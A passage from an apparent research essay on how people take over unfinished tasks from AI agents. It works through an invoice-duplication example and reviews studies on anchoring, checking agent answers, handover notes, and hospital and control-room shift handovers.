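Noticing the mistake helped only a little. Averaged across the six agents, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised a problem and 12.2% when it did not. Agents that noticed often left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. Extra training on successful recoveries raised one model's average awareness from 19.9% to 35.2%, but its completion rate only from 0.2% to 1.9%. So if the resumed invoice agent wrote that something about the retry diagnosis looked wrong, that would be weak evidence that it would stop the duplicates.

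Agents that did not notice an inherited mistake almost always carried on without revisiting the earlier work. Skill on fresh tasks was not a good predictor of whether an agent would notice. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a related set of tasks from the beginning, but recognised at most 18.5% of its own inherited mistakes at any distance. OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% of the same tasks and recognised between 14.1% and 26.1% of its inherited mistakes. Newer models may do better, but their success on new tasks is not enough for a successor to assume so.

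Resuming a task can go badly even when the unfinished work contains no known mistake. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each done once without interruption and once with work on four other unfinished tasks from the same project before the first was finished. The files for each task stayed exactly as the agent had left them, but the share of tasks the agents solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points after switching (range 6.0 to 15.0). Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had already done. One planned to collect changes from all the tasks when it should have submitted the changes for only one.

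The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks without interruption (53.5%), while GLM-5.3 solved the most after switching (43.0%). To predict what a resumed agent will do, the successor therefore needs to know what will be in the agent's context as well as how well it worked before the pause. If the invoice agent has spent the night on three other billing problems, the careful work in yesterday's trace is weaker evidence of how it will behave this morning. These agents, too, were returning to their own work, and the experiment involved no human successors.

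### How well people make these forecasts

Researchers have barely measured how accurately people predict events after reading an agent's records. The AgentGUI experiment scored answers about what had already happened. All 14 participants in the Atlas study reported more confidence in identifying next steps with Atlas, but nobody checked whether those steps were good. For example, a reader who has accepted the retry diagnosis could be very confident that the next step is to approve the timeout.

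There is some evidence that even capable readers miss clues in a model's written reasoning about what it will do. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used the reasoning that small models wrote while answering questions to test predictions of how likely a model was to repeat its answer if it ran again, and how removing parts of the question would change the answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the reasoning as ordinary text, predicted this less accurately than forecasters trained on many examples from the same model. Levy and colleagues expect human readers to have the same difficulty, but they did not test any, and answering a question is much simpler than running a billing system.

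Testing people's predictions would not be difficult. In an experiment in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants watched three earlier runs by a scripted character in a simple grid world and the start of a fourth, then predicted its next five steps. Researchers could run a similar test for takeovers by giving people a trace, asking what the agent will do next, and then resuming the agent in a copy of the system to check their predictions. They could also ask what the scheduled jobs will do and let the copy run overnight.

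In a real takeover, a successor can write down a forecast and compare it with what happens, but acting on the forecast can prevent them from checking it. If they predict duplicate invoices at midnight and stop the second copy at eleven, they won't find out whether the duplicates would have gone out. They can still test a new forecast, that every customer will get exactly one invoice, by counting the invoices in the morning.

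## Anchoring on the agent's account of the problem

The person taking over the invoice task will probably read the agent's closing message first, and so open the trace with retries already in mind. If they then mistakenly approve the longer timeout, anchoring could be the cause, but so could several other habits of mind.

### Anchoring and three things that resemble it

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic anchoring experiments in 1974. In one, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, although they had no reason to think the wheel was informative.

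In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the problem written as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not far enough. This is closer to a takeover than the wheel experiment is, because the students started from a real part of the calculation, much as a successor starts from an agent's partly correct work.

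Applying anchoring to a diagnosis stretches the idea, because a cause is not a number, but software researchers use the term for more than numbers. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) cites a study in which novices programming in pairs tended to anchor on their initial solutions. In the invoice case, a successor anchored on the agent's account would still think the retry code was the most likely cause after finding the second billing job.

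The way a problem is described can affect people's choices even when they are given no first estimate. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 22% chose the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 people dying.

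Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. In overreliance, a person accepts an answer because of where it came from. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this automation bias and distinguishes it from anchoring partly by timing. People with automation bias accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. In anchoring, people agree with the system more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

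| | What the successor does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Finds the second billing job but still mostly blames retries | A different first explanation leads to a different conclusion from the same evidence |
| Framing | Weighs up timeout lengths and never asks what sends invoices | A differently worded question leads to a different decision |
| Confirmation bias | Searches the log for timeouts and stops after finding one | The successor opens only files that could support the retry theory |
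| Overreliance | Approves because the agent is usually right | The successor would question the same diagnosis from a stranger |

One person can easily do all four within ten minutes, but they are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, putting the agent's diagnosis at the end of a report may help someone who anchors on it, but it does nothing for someone who approves without reading.

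The first diagnosis in an agent's account can influence how the reader sees the problem, as can the choice of evidence, the options listed and the question posed. Researchers have tested the first two influences in controlled experiments, though mostly in other fields.

### The diagnosis named first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether people's judgments depend on when they see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and put a red flag on those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the results and could change their answers.

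When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to a judgment before seeing the flag. The results near the 60% threshold are more telling because the AI was almost equally confident about findings just below and just above it, but flagged only those above. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who committed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag itself therefore seems to have influenced radiologists more when they saw it early.

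This influence made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree, those who saw the AI's results first were 96% accurate when the AI was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong. Those who committed to their own judgment first were 94% and 66% accurate. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's results first and 90% for those who committed first.

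The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and revised about 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so they probably dismissed some good advice, and they may have been anchored on their own first diagnosis. A successor who writes down "database fault" before reading the agent's account could become anchored on that diagnosis too.

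The study was small, and the effect came mostly from non-urgent findings. Of the flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups reported 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that people resist anchoring when the stakes are high. They also summarise earlier experiments with non-experts, which had mixed results. Green and Chen found that people were slightly more accurate overall when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice, Buçinca and colleagues found that predicting first made people rely less on wrong advice, and an earlier study by Fogliato's team detected no anchoring.

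The radiologists had the whole X-ray in front of them. Someone taking over a task has to find the evidence, so the first diagnosis can also affect what they look for. Doctors face this when they take over a patient's care. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, uses the term "diagnosis momentum" for the way a tentative label becomes firmer as it passes from one clinician to the next, even without new evidence. The term describes a pattern in clinical errors, not how often it happens. The invoice diagnosis could become firmer in the same way, from "possibly the retry logic" in the agent's reasoning to "caused by the retry logic" in its summary and "retry bug" in the title of the successor's ticket.

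Contrary evidence may not be enough to correct a wrong diagnosis. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley wrote in 2000 about representational errors, in which people notice a cue but misread it because they have the wrong picture of the situation. A successor who finds a billing program on an old server may decide it is a backup, which would be normal there, and go back to reading about retries. The successor has perceived the crucial fact (Level 1) but misinterpreted it (Level 2).

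### The evidence selected

An agent's account also affects where the successor looks. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, examined this with 29 developers, who reviewed short programs containing planted problems. The developers reviewed some programs unaided, some starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic. They analysed 24 of the developers' reviews from each condition.

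The developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with ChatGPT's help, the same as without it. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added very few. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. Their final reviews listed an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for unaided reviews. Most of the additional issues were minor, though the longer reviews would have looked more thorough. Individual reviews covered similar amounts of code in both conditions, but developers working unaided looked in more varied places. Together they commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews.

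Anchoring is one explanation. Another is that developers spent their limited time checking the comments they were given, since the reviews took about as long in either case. A current model would list more of the problems than GPT-4 did, but a reader who looks mainly at what the model lists would presumably still miss the problems it leaves out. In the invoice case, the agent's message would lead such a reader to three files of retry code, all of which may be fine.

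Spadini and colleagues found much less reason to worry. They asked 85 developers to review a code change with two planted bugs of different types. About half also saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out another bug. The researchers expected this comment to help people find the planted bug of the same type as the one in the comment and distract them from the other planted bug.

In one version, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers often overlook. The comment worked as a reminder, and 13 of the 21 developers who saw it found the other missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not. Developers who saw the comment found the bug of a different kind less often (14 of 21, compared with 14 of 17), but this difference could easily be chance. In the other version, the comment was about an unusual input that the code handled wrongly, a mistake reviewers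 normally look for. This comment made no clear difference to how often developers found either bug.

Each comparison involved fewer than 50 people, so these results are stronger evidence against a large, general distraction than against a moderate one. The comments were also true, and each described one bug without claiming to explain everything that was wrong. An agent that mentions a real weakness in the retry code may likewise be giving a useful reminder, but it becomes a problem when the agent presents that weakness as the reason customers get two invoices.

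### The options and the question

The invoice agent offers two choices, to approve a longer timeout or to refuse it, and both are about retries. Even a refusal based on a good understanding of timeouts would leave the real problem unsolved.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that asks for approval before actions it cannot reverse. Four wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. In a later study by the same team, one participant asked to see several options side by side, because people may otherwise "pick what you see first" without comparing them.

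The agent's question also sets the successor's task. "May I lengthen the timeout?" is a request for permission, whereas "What is sending the second invoice?" would require an investigation. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which people who get many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Approval fatigue differs from anchoring because a tired person may approve the timeout without holding any view about retries.

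A person may keep the agent's framing of the problem even after talking to it. Lou and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that repeated exchanges with an agent may amplify misunderstandings that people normally expect a conversation to expose. For example, if the successor asks how long the timeout should be, the agent will probably give a sensible answer, and both will have spent more time on retries.

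### Three studies of people checking an agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

Participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct total. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the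 agent was not using the aquarium's official website but was "just gonna trust it".

These people had written or seen the request and could watch the agent work. The second study was closer to a takeover. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, imagined that they were returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information. They saw one of three summaries of the run, and the full trace was always available:

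- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A text with citations explained the answer and linked phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
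| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Judging an answer by whether the plan seems sensible is unreliable because the agent can still make a mistake at one step, such as reading a price from the wrong page. The flowchart showed the plan more prominently than the execution of each step, which may be why participants caught the fewest errors with it.

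The three percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgements. More importantly, each design had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification and went back to the original trace more often, and this extra effort may have mattered more than the list.

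Participants knew that the agent limited what they could check. One said of agents that supply citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through." Of the three designs, the specification showed the most about what the agent's path left out. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, and thought the other two designs made the result look more certain than it was.

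For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with a recreation of the standard display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks between the interfaces this time, which makes the comparison fairer.

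Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new interface. The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole difference comes from two right answers they rejected with the standard display. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard display.

Their confidence changed more than their accuracy:

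| Judgement | Average confidence, standard display (out of 7) | Average confidence, new interface (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the standard display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful warning. That warning disappeared with the new interface. The figures for missed errors are based on 11 judgements each, and the estimated effect could range from almost zero to very large.

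The added confidence may come from how the researchers made the checklist. They wrote it by hand but deliberately followed the agent's version of events, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Participants may have treated the ticks as independent confirmation, although they only repeated the agent's claims. Some participants also checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

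### An experiment that would isolate anchoring

Anchoring would explain why people accepted answers that came with a sensible-looking process, but so would overreliance, haste or a reasonable belief that good methods usually give good answers. All participants saw the agent's answer before recording an opinion, and nobody judged the same evidence without an answer from the agent or with a different one. The researchers therefore could not measure how much the agent's answer had influenced anyone's judgment.

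A better test would stage the invoice takeover and give every participant the same request, logs and server access. One group would first read the agent's account, which attributes the problem to retries. A second group would first read an equally polished account that gives a different wrong cause, such as customers clicking the order button twice. A third would get no diagnosis. If the first two groups each favoured the cause they had read about, the accounts must have influenced them, because the evidence was identical.

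This alone would not separate anchoring from trust in the agent. To do that, the researchers could truthfully tell half of the readers in the first two groups that the diagnosis was drawn at random from a list of possible causes. These readers would have no more reason to trust it than Tversky and Kahneman's participants had to trust the wheel, so any remaining influence of the diagnosis would be hard to attribute to trust in the agent.

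All the readers would then estimate the probability of each cause, look at a list showing both billing jobs, and estimate the probabilities again. Anchored readers would still give their first cause a higher probability than people who had read no diagnosis would. To measure framing separately, the researchers could vary the last question, asking some readers to approve the timeout and others to identify the source of the second invoice. They could also record which files people opened to see whether they looked only for supporting evidence.

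The experiment would also need cases where the agent was right, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With so many groups, it would take far more than twelve people.

### When trusting the agent is reasonable

When an agent is usually right and time is short, it is often sensible for a successor to believe it. The AI in the radiology study was 94% accurate, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups of radiologists, so the radiologists would have made slightly fewer mistakes by adopting all its answers. Agreeing with an agent is not in itself a sign of bias, even when the agent turns out to be wrong.

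What matters is how much each piece of evidence should change the successor's mind. Suppose that agents have been right in 70% of similar cases, so the successor starts with a probability of 0.70 that retries are the cause. The agent's account then turns out to be clear, detailed and plausible. Suppose an agent produces an account this good with probability 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, since it can write fluently in both cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

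0.70 × 0.9 ÷ (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.63 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.72

Reading a good account should therefore raise the probability by only two percentage points. Suppose the successor instead searches the billing log for a timeout just before each duplicate invoice. This check passes with probability 0.9 if retries are the cause and 0.2 if they are not.

| Evidence | Probability of seeing it if retries are the cause | Probability of seeing it if they are not | Probability that retries are the cause, starting from 0.70 |
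|---|---|---|---|
| The account reads well | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The log check passes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| The log check fails | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

A successor who reads the agent's account and also runs the check, treating them as separate evidence, ends up at 0.92 or 0.25, depending on the check's result. The account makes almost no difference once that result is known.

The numbers are invented, but they help to separate reasonable trust from two mistakes. It is reasonable to start at 0.70 and accept the diagnosis provisionally. Jumping to 0.95 after reading the account gives far too much weight to good writing, and it is a mistake even if retries turn out to be the cause. Lowering the probability only to 0.60 after the check fails is anchoring, because the change is in the right direction but too small.

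Repetition can make the first mistake worse. Three independent accounts of this quality would raise the probability only from 0.70 to about 0.77. The agent's summary, its reasoning and its answer to a follow-up question all come from the same source and probably repeat the same error, so reading all three would raise the probability by less. The green ticks in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were repetition of this kind.

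Whether 0.72 is high enough depends on the decision. Lengthening a timeout takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so a successor could reasonably approve it while still in doubt. Telling every customer that the company has fixed the duplicates would require much more certainty. The starting figure of 0.70 should ideally come from a record of how often the agent's past diagnoses proved right. How often people approved its proposals would not be a suitable basis, because they may have approved them for the same bad reasons.

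### A mentor who knows only the agent's account

Some proposals for safe AI rely on an agent handing decisions to a trusted mentor, who may be a human. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among the models of the world it considers plausible, and sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of catastrophe, but they have to assume the mentor can be trusted not to cause it either. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes the same assumption and adds that researchers must study how feasible it is when each mentor inherits what others have already done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations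 and eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor, which is reassuring only if the mentor chooses well. In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor's choice can depend on the full history of actions and observations, but a person called in halfway through a task may have only the agent's account of that history. If that account contains a wrong diagnosis, the mentor may approve a harmful action that they would have refused had they seen the evidence. This would violate the assumption about the mentor without disproving the theorem. The mentor's agreement would also add little support for the agent's view, because it would be based only on what the agent reported.

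## What a handover note should contain

In the invoice case, the company could give the successor the whole trace, but that takes a long time to read. It could instead provide a handover note, a document written to let a successor continue the task. A note is much quicker to read, but it has to leave out most of what the agent did, and a successor who relies on it alone can't learn what it omits. The closest evidence on how to balance reading time against completeness comes from experiments with AI successors and from studies of people changing shifts in hospitals and control rooms.

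### The full trace or a short note

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared traces and notes using AI successors. They define "handoff debt" as the extra work a successor has to do because the previous agent's work is unexplained or incomplete, such as rerunning a test that has already failed. An agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B started 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with official tests that the agent can't see. KC and Budathoki interrupted it at up to three points in each task: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or similar check following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed check. This produced 181 interruption points.

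At each point they froze the files and had a successor continue from there, once with each of four views of the earlier work:

- Repository only: the files and the original request, with no history.
- Raw trace: the same, plus the full log of the run up to the interruption.
- Summary notes: the files and the request, plus a free-form account that a model wrote from the log.
- Structured notes: the files and the request, plus a form with fixed fields.

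Three successor models (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) made 2,172 takeovers in total. The table shows the median number of agent events (model actions and tool results) and the share of takeovers that ended with code passing the official tests.

| View | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Raw trace | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
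| Summary notes | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

Every form of history saved effort, cutting median events by 57–59% with the raw trace and by 20–46% with notes. The gains in tasks solved were smaller, at 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points for the trace and 1.1 to 10.5 for notes, and the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. The trace results for Qwen and Gemma are also weaker evidence than their p-values of about 0.03 suggest, because KC and Budathoki made nine such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing and treated interruption points from the same task as independent.

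The evidence for savings in effort is much stronger. The savings persisted when the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times with each view. The trace also reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings when each of the three models served as the first agent. These figures leave out the effort of writing the notes, which is small for a model but wouldn't be for a person.

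A handover note should record what already works as well as what remains to be done. The notes helped Devstral largely by preventing it from spoiling finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the task when it was interrupted, so the successor only had to leave the solution intact. Devstral ended with a working solution in 47 of those cases with the files alone and in 60 with summary notes. That difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summary notes. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished, it solved 15 with the files alone, 18 with summary notes, 23 with structured notes and 27 with the trace.

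History also helped after a failed check, because the files don't show which test failed or why the agent then changed the code. At the 31 points of this kind, Devstral solved 6 tasks with the files alone and 12 with either the trace or summary notes. But Gemma solved 12 with the files alone and 10 with summary notes, so the benefit isn't guaranteed, and the numbers are small.

### Reading time for a person

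Reading a long trace takes an AI successor more tokens and a person more time. KC and Budathoki report the size of the first prompt, which is everything the successor received before it started work. If a word takes up six characters and a person reads 240 words a minute, they read 1,440 characters a minute.

| View | Median first prompt | Reading time | Time added by the history |
|---|---|---|---|
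| Repository only | 7,200 characters | 5 minutes | None |
| Summary notes | 9,800 characters | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Structured notes | 10,000 characters | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Raw trace | 87,000 characters | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |

The last figure is (87,000 − 7,200) ÷ 1,440 ≈ 55. One in ten trace prompts was longer than about 150,000 characters, which would take an hour and three quarters to read. The longest would take more than five hours.

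In the AgentGUI experiment, people using the standard dashboard needed an average of 145 seconds to find one fact in a trace. A note that takes two minutes to read therefore saves the successor time if it correctly answers even one question they would otherwise have looked up.

The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody reads a log at a steady 240 words a minute. A reader can skip nine of ten identical file listings in seconds, then may spend ten minutes on one line of an error message because understanding it means opening the code that produced it. A 60-character file path counts as ten words here, but a reader might take it in at a glance or have to compare it letter by letter with another path. Fifty-five minutes is within the range that researchers interviewed for the Atlas study gave for making sense of a run, but it is a poor guide to how long any particular trace will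 take.

Results for models may not hold for people. The raw trace was the best view for all three models on both measures, but a model processes the whole prompt before its first action, while a person skims, gets tired and forgets. For someone with twenty minutes, the trace could easily be the worst of the four views. People also know things the models didn't, so a billing engineer who remembers the old server, for example, may need less explanation of the system and more of what the agent did to it. The successor models were also fairly small and worked on programming tasks with official tests, whereas a person may inherit a task that has none.

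A handover may be able to combine a note with the trace. Chang and colleagues found that coding agents did worse after switching between unfinished tasks, and built a tool that picks out the history relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of the task's state. With the tool, the models they tested solved 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points more tasks after switching. Those agents were resuming their own work, but a person could get much the same combination from a short note that links each claim to the relevant entry in the trace.

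### The fields of the structured note

The structured note in *Handoff Debt* has fourteen fields, half of them filled in by software and half by a model:

- Software recorded whether the repository had changed, which source files had changed, what other files the agent had left behind, the outcome of checks since the last source change, the last checking command, the evidence from that command, and a label for the state of the work, such as "unresolved; needs completion".
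- A model wrote down its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence observed, any failures or errors, the remaining uncertainty, how to undo the changes, and the recommended next action.

A successor should trust the half that software copies from the log more than the half that the model writes. Copying a command and its output adds no exaggeration. In the invoice case, the software would correctly list three changed files and a passing test run, but the model would then write that the retry code was causing the duplicates and recommend a longer timeout. The wrong diagnosis would appear directly below accurate facts that don't support it, and a reader in a hurry could easily take those facts as evidence for it.

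KC and Budathoki compute the label for the state of the work from logs and metadata about the saved files, but elsewhere they use the same categories for whether those files pass the official tests. If the label depended on those tests, the structured notes contained information that a real successor wouldn't have. That information can't explain much of the benefit, though, because summary notes lacked the label and did about as well.

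The form has no field for assumptions or rejected explanations. The closest field is "Remaining uncertainty", but it covers only what the agent was unsure about. The invoice agent treated it as certain that a single program was sending the invoices, so that assumption would not have appeared there.

Fixed fields can also lose information that free text would keep. In one task, the structured note left it unclear whether the earlier work had passed its check. The successor failed with that note but succeeded with the trace and with the free-form summary. In another task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. That note identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix. Each example compares single runs, so luck may have affected the results, but both suggest that a form needs space for information its designer didn't anticipate.

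### What people do at a change of shift

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson, Roth and colleagues looked for 21 handover strategies in observations from space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. The handovers typically lasted 1 to 15 minutes. In every handover, the two people spoke face to face and the person arriving could ask questions.

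They also used written records, to prepare for the conversation rather than replace it. In mission control, the outgoing controller first wrote a one-paragraph summary in the log, and the incoming controller scanned the recent entries. In the nuclear plants, incoming operators "walked the board", checking the control panels and alarms themselves instead of relying on their colleague's word for the state of the plant.

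The observers counted 75 questions over 16 handovers in mission control. Most were meant to open a topic, get more detail or confirm that the incoming controller had understood. Eight were attempts to catch an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Patterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a fresh perspective were better at detecting fixation errors, where somebody fails to revise their view of a situation. An agent's successor also has a fresh perspective, but may lose it by reading a persuasive note before asking any questions.

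Mission controllers also passed on what they thought of the plans. One believed that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be switched off during the shuttle's re-entry, although the decision had been to leave it on. Because the incoming controller knew this, they could argue for switching it off if anyone reopened the decision. A log entry giving only the decision would have left out the disagreement. The two controllers then worked side by side for an hour so the outgoing one could correct any misunderstandings.

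The observers saw no read-backs in any of the four settings. A read-back is a familiar safeguard in which the person receiving information repeats it to confirm that they heard it correctly. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes, so they could have missed some strategies. The study is a good source of ideas because it describes what people do in places where a bad handover can be disastrous, but Patterson and colleagues didn't test whether any of the strategies worked.

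I-PASS, a handover programme tested in hospitals, includes a read-back. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates the main points. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that introduced I-PASS for doctors in training. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that was not preventable barely changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

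But the study doesn't show that the list of headings alone caused the improvement. The programme also included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. The study had no control group and compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, and errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals. The share of observed handovers in which the receiver gave a high-quality synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, and harm that doctors attributed to poor handovers fell by 47%. The study again had no control group, the doctors who reported the harm worked in the units that had adopted the programme, and several of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in handovers.

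*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, judges with moderate certainty that the I-PASS handover programme improves patient safety. It notes that almost all the favourable evidence comes from the programme's developers and that neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients, though some of the outcomes they measured, such as length of stay, may not be sensitive to handovers. In one of those trials, in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, staff covered more of the required items after the training, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme.

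People also have to use a template properly. AHRQ describes a review of SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a simpler format. The review found that training greatly improved how closely staff followed the format in classrooms, but led to only small to moderate improvement in clinical settings.

### What a conversation adds

A note covers only what its writer thought to include, while a conversation lets the successor ask about other things. Follow-up questions may be easier with an agent than with a person, because a successor can often reopen an agent's session days later. In the settings that Patterson and colleagues studied, the outgoing person was usually unreachable after the handover. "Which machines did you check?" is a good question for the invoice agent because the successor can compare the answer with the commands in the trace.

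Asking "Do you know that for sure?" is less useful with an agent than with a colleague. A colleague's hesitation is informative because they may have doubts that they never wrote in the log. The invoice agent has only the history that led it to blame retries, so it may well repeat the diagnosis. It is more useful to ask what the agent looked at that would have been different if retries were not the cause.

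Read-back checks whether the successor understood the agent's message, not whether the message is true. A successor can accurately repeat the agent's claim that retries caused the duplicate invoices and still be wrong. It makes more sense to read the situation back to the person who made the original request, saying that each customer should get one invoice and that the agent has changed how the program retries requests. That person might reply that the duplicates began the week the company moved to a new server, which the agent had no way of knowing.

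### A note for the invoice case

The evidence favours a short note that separates recorded facts from the agent's interpretation and answers some of the questions a careful colleague would ask. The invoice agent could have left the following note when it asked for approval. The note doesn't mention the second billing job because the agent hadn't found it.

| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Stop customers from getting duplicate invoices | First message |
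| Observations | Three files of retry code have changed | Diff |
| | All tests passed at 4:10 p.m. | Tool result |
| | Before the edits, a late answer could make the program send a second invoice | Original code |
| Inference | Retries caused the duplicates that customers received | Reading the code; no invoices or billing logs examined |
| Untested assumptions | Only one copy of the billing program is running | Not checked |
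| | The live system runs the same code that the agent read | Not checked |
| Rejected explanations | None; the agent investigated only retries | Trace |
| Open actions | Decide whether to lengthen the timeout, which has not changed | Waiting for a person |
| | Look for a timeout in the billing log just before each duplicate | Not started |
| | If duplicates continue once the new code is live, look for another cause | Depends on the next billing run |

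The note takes about a minute to read. Its most valuable entry is the assumption that only one copy of the program is running, which is marked "not checked". A successor who sees this can list the jobs on each server and find the second copy, which is the real cause, even though the agent had not detected it.

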